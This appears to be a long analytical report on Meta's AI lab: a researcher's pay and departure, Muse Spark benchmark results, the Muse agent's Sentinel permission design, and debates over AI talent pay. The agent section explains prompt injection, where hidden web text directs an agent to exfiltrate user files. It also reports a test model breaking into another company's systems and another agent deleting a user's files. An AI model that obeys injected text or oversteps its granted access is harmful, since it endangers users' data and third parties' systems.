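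The value of a private company's shares usually comes from its latest funding round, which may be months old. Employees often need the company's permission to sell, though *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* notes that some of Anthropic's staff had already sold shares privately to investors. Many private companies require a sale or flotation of the company, as well as time served, before stock units pay out, partly to spare employees a tax bill on shares they can't sell. Without a sale or flotation, those units may never pay out.

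A planned IPO makes private stock more attractive. Kahn and Goldman wrote in January 2026 that researchers might consider options in Anthropic or OpenAI less risky than those in younger labs, and that IPOs within a year or two would let employees of the two companies cash out much sooner. Someone who joins shortly before the IPO can also gain if the public price is higher than the value the company used for the stock award.

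But employees generally have to accept a lock-up, a period after the flotation in which they may not sell their shares. Before Anthropic listed, it was considering longer lock-ups than usual, along with a plan to let existing shareholders sell some stock in the flotation itself, according to Newsquawk's *Anthropic considers letting shareholders sell in IPO, reports The Information*. If the price falls during a lock-up, an employee cannot sell, whereas someone with vested Meta shares usually could.

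## What Meta's lab released while he was there

When Tulloch rejoined Meta in October 2025, the company's newest large model was Llama 4, then six months old. Over the next eleven months Meta released four versions of a new model, Muse Spark, along with several smaller models and the Muse agent. Muse Spark improved quickly, but at each release at least one rival's model scored higher overall.

### Muse Spark, April to September 2026

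Meta announced Muse Spark, the first public model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, on April 8, 2026. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that the company called it "a ground-up overhaul of our AI efforts". Channel Post MEA's *Meta Launches Muse Spark to Supercharge Meta AI Performance* reported that Meta had spent nine months rebuilding the software and methods it uses to train models, and that it planned to check each generation of Muse before building a larger one. The rebuild therefore began around July 2025, about three months before Tulloch arrived.

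The most convenient independent measure of the lab's progress is the Intelligence Index, which combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one score. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs it on models from all the main developers. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gives the April model 52 points, compared with 18 for Llama 4 Maverick, the better of Meta's two models from the year before. Muse Spark, unlike Llama 4, is a reasoning model, and part of the gain probably came from that technique, which rivals already used. Three models still scored higher: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *Life After Llama* puts the top score at 57.

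Muse Spark was strongest at understanding images, where only Gemini scored higher. It was also efficient, producing 58 million tokens (fragments of words) to complete the index, compared with 157 million for Claude Opus 4.6.

Muse Spark's weak point was agentic work, in which a model uses software to complete a long task. On a test of realistic office tasks, which uses chess-style ratings, it got 1,427 and GPT-5.4 got 1,676. On the usual scale for such ratings, GPT-5.4's work would beat Muse Spark's in about four out of five comparisons.

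In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave agentic tasks more weight in the index, and the April model's score fell from 52 to 43. GPT-5.4 scored 51 on the revised index, and its lead over the April model grew from at most five points in April to eight.

**Version 1.1** came out on July 9. It could take in a million tokens, up from 262,000, and outside developers could build on it. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) gives it 51 points, eight more than the April model on the revised index but nine fewer than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The gains were mainly in science, coding and knowledge. The model also made up far fewer answers, largely because it declined more questions. On a test of factual knowledge, it attempted 82% of the questions, down from 95%, and its accuracy fell from 45% to 41%.

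Users also rated Muse Spark 1.1 highly, and it ranked sixth in blind comparisons between pairs of anonymous answers, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. But Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, noted that Meta had compared it with older models from OpenAI and Anthropic and had not said how it did against their newest ones. On one coding leaderboard, it trailed both companies' flagship models.

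**Version 1.2** followed on August 5. Meta described it as a coding update in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*. The company had put much more computing power into training on coding tasks, and had trained the model together with Muse Code, its new coding agent, so that the model practised inside the tool customers would use. The independent results in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026), however, show a gain of two points on one coding test and a loss of two on another. The big improvement was in office work, where the model's rating rose 260 points to fifth place among the models tested. Its overall score was 54, seven behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

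**Version 1.3** came out on September 2, a week before Tulloch announced his exit. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) gives it 61 points, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and five behind Claude Fable 5.1. It completed 47% of tasks on a test of using a bank's customer-service tools, up from 35%. Its score on research-level physics rose from 18% to 26%, but it did slightly worse at reasoning over long documents. A "max" version, which reasons for longer, scored 62 points, but only Meta's partners could use it. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* reported that Meta wanted to do more safety testing before a wider release.

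| Version | Release date in 2026 | Score at release | Best rival's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 8 | 52 | 57 | 5 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 9 | 51 | 60 (Claude Fable 5) | 9 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 5 | 54 | 61 (Claude Opus 5) | 7 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2 | 61 | 66 (Claude Fable 5.1) | 5 |

The table makes the progress look more uneven than it was, because the index changed in June and again on August 6, when Artificial Analysis (2026) improved its grading and most scores rose slightly. On the August scale, versions 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 score 53, 57 and 61 points, and the best rivals when each version was released score 62, 63 and 66. The gap therefore shrank from nine points to six and then five over two months.

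Alexandr Wang went beyond these numbers, calling version 1.3 competitive with Claude Fable 5.1, better than GPT-5.6 Sol at coding and ahead of any current Chinese model, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. Overall, it was one point ahead of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. But on the banking test, GLM-5.3 and another Chinese model, Qwen3.8 Max, both beat the version available to Meta's customers.

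Meta's clearest advantage was cost. Version 1.3 cost $0.55 per task on the index, against about $0.95 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and no model that scored 59 or more was cheaper. Wang called the pricing "aggressive", so it may partly reflect how much Meta was willing to spend to win customers.

Scores like these can also mislead, because developers can tune a model to well-known tests. Weiss recalled that critics accused Meta in April 2025 of manipulating results for an earlier model, and that a Meta AI executive at the time denied training on test questions. Artificial Analysis does its own testing, so it doesn't rely on developers' reported results, but this doesn't rule out tuning. On September 4, two days after version 1.3 came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) added harder tasks and more private questions to its index.

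A later overhaul of the index lowered scores much further. Artificial Analysis now gives the "max" version of Muse Spark 1.3 a score of 37, and its *Muse Spark Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* estimates 31 for the April model. This six-point lead can't be compared with the larger gains on the old index because the tests are different.

Meta also released more specialised models. Muse Image and Muse Video, which generate pictures and video, came out on July 7. Weiss called the results impressive, but many Instagram users were furious that other people could use the tools to alter photos from their public accounts without asking. Meta also lists Muse Voice Transcribe, which turns speech into text for $0.18 an hour.

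### Which Muse models were open

The Muse models dated from April. The main one, Muse Spark, was proprietary, meaning that Meta did not release its parameters. According to Artificial Analysis, it was Meta's first frontier model without open weights. Mark Zuckerberg promised in April that the family would later include "new open source models". No open source family came out with the Muse agent on September 8, although Albergotti's article on Tulloch's reportedly delayed exit referred to a "new family of open source AI models" launched along with it.

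By the time of Albergotti's article, Meta had released one language model that fits the description, Muse Glimmer. It came out on August 10 and was Meta's first open model in more than a year. Constantin reported on September 2 that Meta still planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 and had not decided about 1.3. Albergotti was therefore probably describing the whole Muse family based on what Meta had promised for it. Nothing suggests that Tulloch stayed for another open release that the press missed.

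Glimmer is far smaller than Muse Spark. It has 30 billion parameters and runs on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Meta trained it on text that Muse Spark generated, a method called distillation, which passes some of a large model's ability to a smaller one. Two more rounds of training made it better at handling long prompts and working as an agent.

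Engineers stored each of Glimmer's parameters in only four bits so that the model would fit on a home computer. This cut the memory it needs from about 55 gigabytes to under 20. They also sped it up by adding a second, smaller model that drafts the next stretch of text for Glimmer to check, which is faster than having Glimmer generate every word itself.

Meta reported that Glimmer beat two models of similar size, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, on half of about two dozen tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its own tests and found Glimmer good at using tools. Glimmer scored 24% on the banking test, compared with 17% for Qwen3.6 27B.

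Glimmer has an Apache 2.0 licence (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). This lets anyone use, modify and sell the model without paying Meta. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) welcomed the licence as an improvement on Llama's "janky" ones.

Meta released the larger open model, Muse Spark Open, on October 15, five weeks after Tulloch announced his departure. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as the August version. It has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion of them, about 5%, for each token. Two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can run it, since together they hold the whole model and need to read only a small part of it at a time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the company gave this edition extra safety training because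 open weights carry risks of their own.

Muse Spark Open's licence is more restrictive than Glimmer's. Meta wrote a new one, the Muse Model License, with "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free, which implies that some businesses would need to pay or get permission. Glimmer's licence can therefore fairly be called "open source", but "open-weight" is more accurate for Muse Spark Open. Muse Spark 1.3, the newest version when Tulloch left, is still proprietary.

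### How the Muse agent works

Meta launched Muse on September 8 after testing it on employees under the name Hatch, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Meta debuts its 'secure by design' personal AI agent Muse*. Schenck (2026) wrote in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* that the agent runs on Muse Spark, but did not specify a version. It was probably 1.3, because Wang had told Axios six days earlier that its improvements would help with personal agents.

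Suppose that a user wants to fly to Denver on Friday for less than $300. The job would go roughly like this:

1. The user sends the request as a text message, in the Muse app, on the web or through WhatsApp.
2. The model breaks the job into steps, such as searching for flights, comparing them, filling in the passenger's details and paying.
3. Muse carries out the steps on a virtual machine, a walled-off computer that exists as software in Meta's data centre. Each user has a separate one. It includes a browser, and the user can watch what Muse does there.
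4. When Muse tries to reach a website or a connected account, a separate system called Sentinel compares the action with the permissions the user has given. It then allows the action, blocks it or refers it to the user.
5. The user approves or refuses sensitive actions. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi lists transferring money, completing a purchase and sending an email as examples.

According to Mathrubhumi, Muse works with stand-in codes, so it does not need to see the user's passwords or card details. Link, a service from the payments company Stripe, issues a single-use card number for each purchase, so a thief who copied the number could not use it again.

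Sentinel is separate from Muse because outsiders can trick language models. A web page might contain hidden text telling an agent to send the user's files to a stranger, an attack called prompt injection. If Muse followed those instructions, Sentinel could still stop the files from leaving the virtual machine. Sentinel's approval requests go directly to the user, so a hijacked model could not reword them to look harmless.

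This protection depends on the permissions that users grant. They can let Muse read their email but not send any, or give it access for a single task or a limited time, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. Sentinel is less likely to step in when a user has granted broad access. Too many requests are also a risk, because people start approving them without reading. Meta's executives told Axios they knew of this problem, and Muse can carry out lower-risk tasks without asking again if the user has already authorised them.

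The virtual machine also runs on Meta's own computers. Company policy forbids staff from looking at users' Muse data, but they technically could. At launch, Meta said it would release a confidential version that even the company could not see into before the end of 2026. By default, Meta can use the requests people send to its models, but users can turn this off.

Muse is free, with subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month for heavy users. Wang said the "vast majority" would not need to pay. Muse has no advertising, but Meta is looking at ways to earn money from purchases. The full title of Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent "Built for Everyone". ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) reported that at launch it was available only to people aged 18 or over in the United States.

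### Early reactions

Launch-week articles mostly describe Muse and Meta's plans for it, and few of their judgments come from using it. Albergotti (2026), in *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, thought Muse could be many people's first experience of AI that acts for them as well as answers questions. He doubted that they would trust Meta with their email, calendars and health information, and he counted the word "secure" 11 times in the press release. Schenck saw little difference between Muse and what the other big AI companies were offering.

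None of these articles reports a failure by Muse. Axios illustrated the danger with another company's product, an OpenClaw agent that deleted files from the computer of Summer Yue, who works at Meta. Axios also reported that the restaurant-booking service Resy deletes the accounts of people who use automated agents. That could be a problem for Muse, since reserving a table is one of the tasks Meta advertised.

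Meta had already had one serious incident during testing, when a contractor gave a model internet access and the model broke into another company's systems. Axios did not connect that incident to the Muse agent. Wang told Axios that Meta had "not yet had to pause" any work over safety, as other leading labs had, but was spending more on safety.

### What Tulloch contributed

Tulloch belonged to TBD Lab, so he very likely worked on Muse Spark. A Chinese news report also says he worked on Muse. Neither his membership in the lab nor the report shows what he did or how much it mattered.

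Meta's publications don't identify Tulloch's work, because they credit the models to the division as a whole. The *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) lists "Meta Superintelligence Lab" as its only author, and the announcement of Muse Spark Open is signed the same way. No colleague appears to have described his work publicly either, so nobody outside the company can measure his contribution.

Tulloch joined three months into the rebuild, after the team had probably made many of its basic decisions about Muse Spark. He was at Meta for the remaining six months before the April release and for all the work on versions 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. Meta also released the agent and Glimmer while he was there.

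Muse Spark's low running costs are not good evidence of Tulloch's contribution, even though making models run efficiently is one of his specialities. The cost of a task depends on how many tokens the model uses and what Meta charges for each one. Meta's management sets the price and kept it the same from version 1.1 to 1.3. The number of tokens depends largely on how the team trained the model, and version 1.2 used about 36% more output tokens per task than version 1.1. Efficient engineering could have reduced what Meta itself paid to serve each token, but the company has not published that figure.

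### Releases after he left

Meta introduced its next large models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on October 12, about a month after Tulloch announced his exit. The company built them "to run personal and professional agents", according to the full title of Riley (2026), *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*. Meta claimed that Muse Wonder matched ChatGPT and Claude but did not say whether it would publish the weights, according to Constantin (2026), *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*.

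Wang had made a similar claim about Muse Spark 1.3 in September, when it was five points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index.

Tulloch may well have worked on Muse Wonder, since large models take months to develop and Wang told Axios on September 2 that Meta had "more powerful models that are in development". The model came out so soon after he left that it is weak evidence of how the lab manages without him.

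## The case that Meta's hiring paid off

Mark Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang have argued since 2025 that a few exceptional researchers with plenty of computing power can build better AI models than a large organisation can. This would justify very high pay, because a company that needs only a few dozen people can spend far more on each. They chose the strategy and have every reason to call it a success, but their argument is specific enough for outsiders to check parts of it.

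### Few people, many chips

In Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Zuckerberg said he had become more convinced that "small talent-dense teams" were best for frontier research. He contrasted them with the teams behind Instagram and the advertising system, where hundreds or thousands of people can test separate improvements without knowing how the rest works. For superintelligence, he wanted "the smallest group that can hold the whole thing in their head".

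An Instagram engineer can try a new ranking rule on a small share of users and keep it if they respond well. The parts of a large training run are harder to separate. A change to the data may call for a different model design, which may run slowly on the available chips, so it helps if the same few people understand all three.

龙's *扎克伯格谈Muse* summarises a September 2026 interview in which Zuckerberg blamed the failure of Llama 4 on how he had organised the work. He had modelled it on Instagram's recommendation system, with hundreds of people or more working in parallel, when it needed a small, close team. He described the period after the release as his scariest moment. The Executive Brief's *Zuckerberg says breakthroughs need a dozen elite AI researchers, not hundreds* quotes him as saying on a podcast that progress takes "a very strong group of a dozen or a couple dozen people".

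Wang made a related argument in an October 2026 interview, published in Chinese in 虎嗅网's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026). He compared research to digging for diamonds, where most digging finds nothing and a few finds account for nearly all the value, rather than to building a skyscraper, where extra workers make steady progress. If he is right, someone slightly better at choosing where to dig could be worth many times an average colleague.

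Small teams also leave more computing power for each person, which Zuckerberg offered recruits as a reason to join. If a lab set aside 20,000 chips for experiments, a thousand researchers would have 20 each, and 50 researchers would have 400 each. An experiment that takes 40 days on 20 chips would take two days on 400, if the work divides perfectly. But the 50 researchers together would run no more experiments than the thousand would. The lab gains only if they choose better experiments or learn more from getting each result sooner.

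AI tools may strengthen the case for small teams. In January 2026, Zuckerberg said that "a single, very talented person" could now do some projects that used to need big teams, according to Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026). Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, said that output per engineer had risen 30% since the start of 2025, largely because of AI coding agents. That figure covers Meta's engineers in general, so it supports buying good tools more than it supports paying any one person hundreds of millions of dollars.

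### One salary beside the computing budget

The offer that Tulloch refused was worth $1.5 billion in the best case, or $250 million a year. Using such a high figure makes this a demanding test of the claim that pay is small compared with the cost of the machines.

Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reported that Meta's capital spending, mostly on data centres and the equipment in them, was $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The company expected to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion over the whole year. $250 million is 0.18% of the midpoint of that range, or about 16 hours of capital spending at the third-quarter rate.

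A researcher on $250 million a year would therefore cover their pay by helping Meta get 0.18% more useful work out of a year's capital spending. That seems a modest requirement. On the October 2026 earnings call, Zuckerberg said he planned to make Muse use computing power ten times as efficiently within a year, according to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！* (2026). That target is for a whole team and Meta has not yet reached it, but it suggests that gains far larger than a fraction of a percent are still available.

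However, no researcher improves everything that Meta buys. Li told analysts in July 2025 that the company's computing capacity also served its advertising and recommendation systems, and some of the money goes on buildings. Meta does not publish the share that goes to training and running its large models. The gain needed to cover the salary rises quickly as that share shrinks:

| Part of the $140 billion that the researcher's work affects | Gain needed to cover $250 million |
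|---|---|
| All of it ($140 billion) | 0.18% |
| A tenth ($14 billion) | 1.8% |
| A hundredth ($1.4 billion) | 18% |

The gain also has to exceed what a cheaper engineer would have delivered. If Meta could have got 1.5% from someone paid $5 million a year, the star has to improve on that by enough to justify the other $245 million.

If about 200 researchers shared the use of a tenth of Meta's capital spending, each would direct some $70 million a year. A $250 million salary would be more than three times that, so it makes sense only for someone whose work lets the others do more with their shares, for instance by speeding up the system they all use to train models. Tulloch is known for such work, on large training runs and inference, which helps explain why Zuckerberg wanted him in particular.

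Pay is a less trivial sum for the whole group of recruits. If 50 of the specialists Meta hired in the summer of 2025 each earned $75 million a year, the top of the range that Wired reported and Meta disputed, they would cost $3.75 billion a year, or 2.7% of capital spending. Most of them surely earned less. But if their work affected only a tenth of capital spending, Meta would need to get 27% more value from that tenth to cover the $3.75 billion.

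Stock compensation across the company is larger still, at $7.66 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (Meta, 2026). Three months of Tulloch's hypothetical salary would be about 0.8% of that. Stock compensation totalled $13.7 billion in the first half of the year, up 52% from a year earlier, although the number of employees had fallen by 1%. Depreciation and amortisation, which spread the cost of machines and buildings over their useful lives, came to $12.4 billion over the same six months.

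So Meta spent more on stock pay for all its staff in that half-year than on depreciation of all its equipment. Depreciation will probably become the larger expense as the new data centres come into use. In October 2025, Meta (2025) expected infrastructure to add the most to its costs in 2026, followed by pay.

### Paying to protect a larger bet

Another argument for the salaries is that they were insurance. In *Muse Wonder*, an interview published by Cheeky Pint (2026), Zuckerberg recalled that at the end of 2025 he was about to commit $100 billion or $200 billion without having seen the models, and that he asked Wang, "are you sure this is going to work?" Meta's finance chief warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms", according to Witman (2026) in *A 44-minute call and a memo*.

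If $100 billion was at risk, paying a researcher $250 million would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of losing it by a quarter of a percentage point. Nobody could measure a change that small, so Zuckerberg would have had to rely on his own judgement of the researcher.

Meta was also unlikely to lose the full amount. Li had said in July 2025 that the company was building infrastructure that it could use for different purposes, and it could run advertising systems on chips its AI lab did not need. If Meta could recover half the value that way, the researcher would have to cut the chance of failure by half a percentage point.

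### What Meta got in return

Meta had Llama 4 when its hiring campaign began, and by September 2026 it had Muse Spark 1.3, which Wang described to Axios as "very competitive with frontier models". In its report on Tulloch's exit, The Wall Street Journal also called Meta's recent models competitive and mentioned the company's very cheap coding agent, according to *Meta 明星 AI 研究员安德鲁 · 塔洛克宣布离职* (杨, 2026).

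According to 虎嗅网's summary of the Wang interview, the team made a prototype of the Muse agent in a week or two in February 2026, then spent seven months making it reliable. They listed more than a hundred things the agent should be able to do, and tested and trained it on each. Wang said fewer than 200 people did the work.

All of this happened while Tulloch was at Meta, though his part in it is unknown. According to Albergotti, he put off leaving until it was released. On the most favourable reading, Meta needed him for one urgent job, he finished it, and the company kept any stock that had not vested when he left. If so, Meta got what it paid for in eleven months, and the length of his stay is weak evidence of whether hiring him was a mistake.

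Early demand for Muse was strong. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts within about six weeks, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026). In the third-quarter results that Meta (2026) published in October, Zuckerberg said "our investments are paying off".

The number of accounts is weak evidence for that, since Muse is free to start using and Meta can promote it to the 3.6 billion people who use its apps every day. Some of the 10 million may have tried it only once. Li also told analysts in July 2025 not to expect meaningful revenue from generative AI that year or the next, so growth in Meta's advertising business in 2026 shows little about whether the new lab has earned back its cost.

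Meta had not caught up with the leaders by the time Tulloch resigned, since each version of Muse Spark had scored below at least one rival's model at its release. In the October results, Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model", which implies that nothing Meta released before Tulloch announced his exit had qualified. In July 2025 he had promised models that would "push the frontier in the next year or so". Muse Wonder arrived more than 14 months later, so even if it is a frontier model, it was slightly late.

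Meta replies that it was also competing on price. When version 1.1 came out, Zuckerberg wrote that the company wanted strong models "at very low cost", as Weiss reported. This is a sensible aim for a company that hopes to give an agent to billions of people, most of whom will never pay for it. But Zuckerberg said he was hiring for superintelligence, and a cheap model slightly behind the best is a more modest result.

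### What else changed

Zuckerberg's account of Llama 4 weakens the case for the hiring. If the main fault was that too many people worked in parallel, he could have given the chips to 20 of the best researchers already at Meta and let them work undisturbed. He would presumably answer that Meta had too few people who had already trained a better model. That may well be true, but Meta changed the structure and the people at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the results which mattered more.

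Meta also sharply increased its spending on computing. According to Fortune (2026), its capital spending was $72 billion in 2025, and it expected to spend about twice that in 2026. The lab also rebuilt its training software and adopted reasoning methods that competitors already used. Some of the inspiration for Muse came from outside Meta. Wang said Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and the open-source agent OpenClaw helped persuade him and Nat Friedman, who ran Meta's AI products, that personal agents would work.

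The size of the successful team is also unclear. Zuckerberg spoke of a couple of dozen people and Wang said fewer than 200, but 虎嗅网 also reported that more than 200 researchers answered directly to Wang. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) described Wang as overseeing thousands of engineers, scientists and product managers, with the expensive recruits at the top.

A few dozen people may have made the most important decisions, but they relied on the rest of a large company for data, chips and a finished product. Weiss reported that in March 2026 Zuckerberg set up an Applied AI unit, which moved engineers into data collection that some of them found mind-numbing.

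Nobody can observe what Meta would have built without the star recruits. It had no second lab with the same chips and ordinary salaries for comparison, and other companies differ from Meta in more than their hiring. When an analyst asked Zuckerberg in July 2025 how he would judge progress, he began with the quality of the people on the teams. That measures only whether Meta hired well by its own standards. A few months later, according to TipRanks, he claimed that the lab had the highest "talent density" in the industry, though there is no agreed way to measure it.

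Zuckerberg's other measures were more useful. They included the quality of the models and how much the leading ones improved Meta's other AI systems. Meta could measure that improvement by running an advertising system with and without help from a new model and comparing the revenue. A large gain would show the model's value, but it would still be hard to say how much of that value came from Tulloch or anyone else.

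### Resentment over pay

Very high offers can also drive away an employer's existing staff. Meta's stock compensation in the second quarter of 2026 averaged about $101,000 per employee, or roughly $400,000 at an annual rate. A salary of $250 million equals the average annual stock pay of more than 600 employees. An experienced engineer who does similar work for a hundredth of a newcomer's pay has reason to ask for more or look for another job.

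Keeping those people content could cost more than the star's salary. If Meta gave 1,000 of its existing AI staff an extra $500,000 a year each, that would cost $500 million, twice the hypothetical salary. The 52% rise in stock compensation could include such raises, but it could equally reflect large awards to new recruits, and Meta does not report the two separately.

There is good evidence of unhappiness at Meta but little that ties it to pay. Weiss wrote that staff "felt whiplashed" as Zuckerberg and Wang rebuilt the AI teams. Fortune (2025) reported that some executives were expected to leave and that at least one team had shut down, and linked both to Wang's reorganisation. In May 2026, Meta announced job cuts affecting about 8,000 employees. Any of these could have driven good researchers away even without a pay gap, although colleagues' enormous salaries probably added to the unhappiness.

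Meta has defended the premium more than the gap. Bosworth told staff in 2025 that the premium was for a small number of leadership roles. In January 2026 Zuckerberg said he wanted talented people to choose Meta as the place where they could "make the greatest impact". That reason to stay does not depend on relative pay, but it is probably more persuasive to somebody with 400 chips than to somebody collecting data for them.

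### What investors thought

Investors have been divided on Meta's overall spending. Its shares fell sharply in October 2025 after Zuckerberg said the company would spend even more on AI in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025). He told analysts that he wanted to be sure "we're not underinvesting".

A year later the shares rose more than 5% in after-hours trading when Meta reported its third-quarter results, even though the company had spent $2.1 billion more cash than it brought in. Before those results, Melissa Otto of S&P Global wrote that investors still wanted clarity on how the spending would turn into returns, Gerut reported. Investors were judging a budget of some $140 billion, and the share price also responded to advertising revenue and legal costs. Even a $250 million salary is too small a part of that budget for the market's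 reaction to show whether a researcher was worth what Meta paid.

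## The case that pay does not hold researchers

Meta's rivals have argued since the summer of 2025 that money attracts researchers but does not keep them. They say someone who moves for a huge offer can move again for a larger one, while people who believe in a lab's purpose, or expect it to win, will stay for less than they could earn elsewhere. The best-known supporters of this view are Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Both made this argument while Meta was trying to hire their employees.

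### Missionaries and mercenaries

Altman made his version of this argument in a memo to OpenAI's researchers around July 1, 2025, after Meta had hired several of their colleagues. "Missionaries will beat mercenaries," he wrote, according to Gizmodo, meaning that people who work for a cause will beat people who work for whoever pays most. Parekh notes in *AI*, a newsletter post about the contest for staff, that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, had already used the contrast for years.

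Altman also predicted that Meta's approach would "lead to very deep cultural problems", according to Fortune (2025). He claimed, in a passage Fortune took from Wired, that Meta had missed its top targets and "had to go quite far down their list". Only Meta knows who was on the list, but it thought highly enough of one recruit from OpenAI, Shengjia Zhao, to name him chief scientist of Meta Superintelligence Labs within about a month.

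Altman appealed to money as well as purpose to keep his staff. In the same memo he wrote that OpenAI's stock had "much, much more upside" than Meta's, according to the financial news service TheFly, and he said the company was reviewing pay for its whole research organisation. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told employees that it was "recalibrating comp", as The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent* reported. OpenAI's leaders evidently thought that missionaries might leave too if the pay gap grew wide enough. Their behaviour better fits the more modest claim that a lab has to pay near the market rate, and that purpose then decides between roughly comparable offers.

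Amodei took a harder line, telling all of Anthropic's staff on Slack that the company would not "compromise our compensation principles" or its "principles of fairness" when individuals received outside offers (Shibu, 2025, *‘We Don’t Negotiate’*). If Anthropic had matched Meta's offers, an employee Zuckerberg happened to approach would have earned far more than a colleague doing the same job.

Amodei's other argument was about who accepts such offers. He said on a podcast that Meta was "trying to buy something that cannot be bought", meaning commitment to a company's mission, and that "there are selection effects here", Fortune (2025) reported. Suppose a lab makes a huge offer to 100 researchers, half of whom care mainly about pay. If 40 of that half accept and only ten of the others do, 40 of the lab's 50 recruits will be people a larger offer could tempt away.

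Amodei said that many Anthropic employees had turned Meta down and that some "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg", according to Fortune (2025). Benjamin Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, gave a similar account, though Wccftech reported that he did not blame anyone for considering the offers. Jin and Hagey counted at least two Meta hires from Anthropic and at least ten from OpenAI, which supports both accounts. But Anthropic was smaller than OpenAI, so Meta had fewer people to approach there.

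Refusing Meta also turned out well financially. Anthropic was close to raising money at a valuation of $170 billion when Amodei spoke in the summer of 2025, and by February 2026 its valuation was $380 billion, according to Fortune (2026). An employee whose shares were worth $20 million at the first valuation would have had about $45 million at the second, ignoring dilution from new shares. Meta's shareholders, by contrast, lost money over the year to May 2026. An employee who expected this could have refused Zuckerberg without caring about the mission, and Altman appealed to that calculation when he spoke of "upside".

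### Anthropic's doubts about its own recruits

Amodei continued to make the case for purpose in 2026. In February he said that he spent "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on Anthropic's culture. In March he again credited the mission for keeping staff, as AInauten's *Anthropic CEO Credits 'Mission' for Staff Retention* reported. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $19 billion by then, so its employees' loyalty could come from either the mission or their fast-growing wealth.

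By August Amodei seemed less sure. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) cited a source who said he worried that new people were coming for the money rather than the mission. Many readers found this funny. TNW's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries* quoted one reply, "Local man discovers economy". It also quoted a more serious objection from the engineer Gergely Orosz, who found the complaint strange from a company that reportedly pays more than any other AI lab. That ranking is plausible, but TNW published no salary figures to support it, so it is a weaker basis for comparing Anthropic with Meta than its frequent repetition suggests.

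Anthropic tries to find out in interviews why people want to join. According to Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026), every candidate has a "culture interview" with an employee. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. Others remembered a more general question about safety and revenue. An anonymous poster on the workplace site Blind said they had told the interviewer they would not be happy to see the stock become worthless, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer.

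Interviewers may learn little from such a question once candidates know which answer the company prefers. Some applicants to AI companies pay thousands of dollars for coaching and mock interviews, and they can prepare for this question as easily as for a technical one. A person's commitment is easier to judge when they have to give something up for it. Meta's offers in 2025 were such a test, although Anthropic's rising valuation made them easy to refuse. A long fall in Anthropic's share price would be a harder test.

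Purpose can also be a reason to leave. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic the same week Tulloch left Meta, because of the danger Coxon saw in the race to build self-improving AI. Someone indifferent to the mission might well have stayed and waited for Anthropic's flotation. TNW reported in August that more than 1,300 employees of AI labs had signed a letter warning that AI development could outpace efforts to control it. A lab that recruits people for their principles is more likely to lose them if they decide it has broken those principles.

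Tom Blomfield, a co-founder of the British bank Monzo, also left Anthropic recently. He announced in July 2026 that he was joining to work on computing capacity and left after less than six months, according to Tech.eu's *Tom Blomfield has left Anthropic after less than six months* (2026), published six days after the company's flotation. His stay was shorter than Tulloch's at Meta. However, the investment firm SignalFire found in 2025 that Anthropic kept a larger share of its staff than Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta did, as TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reported.

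### Who has left Meta Superintelligence Labs

People began leaving Meta's new division within weeks of its formation. By late August 2025, Business Insider had counted at least eight departures, according to Gizmodo, and a Meta spokesperson said such losses were normal. Some of the eight were longtime employees, not new recruits.

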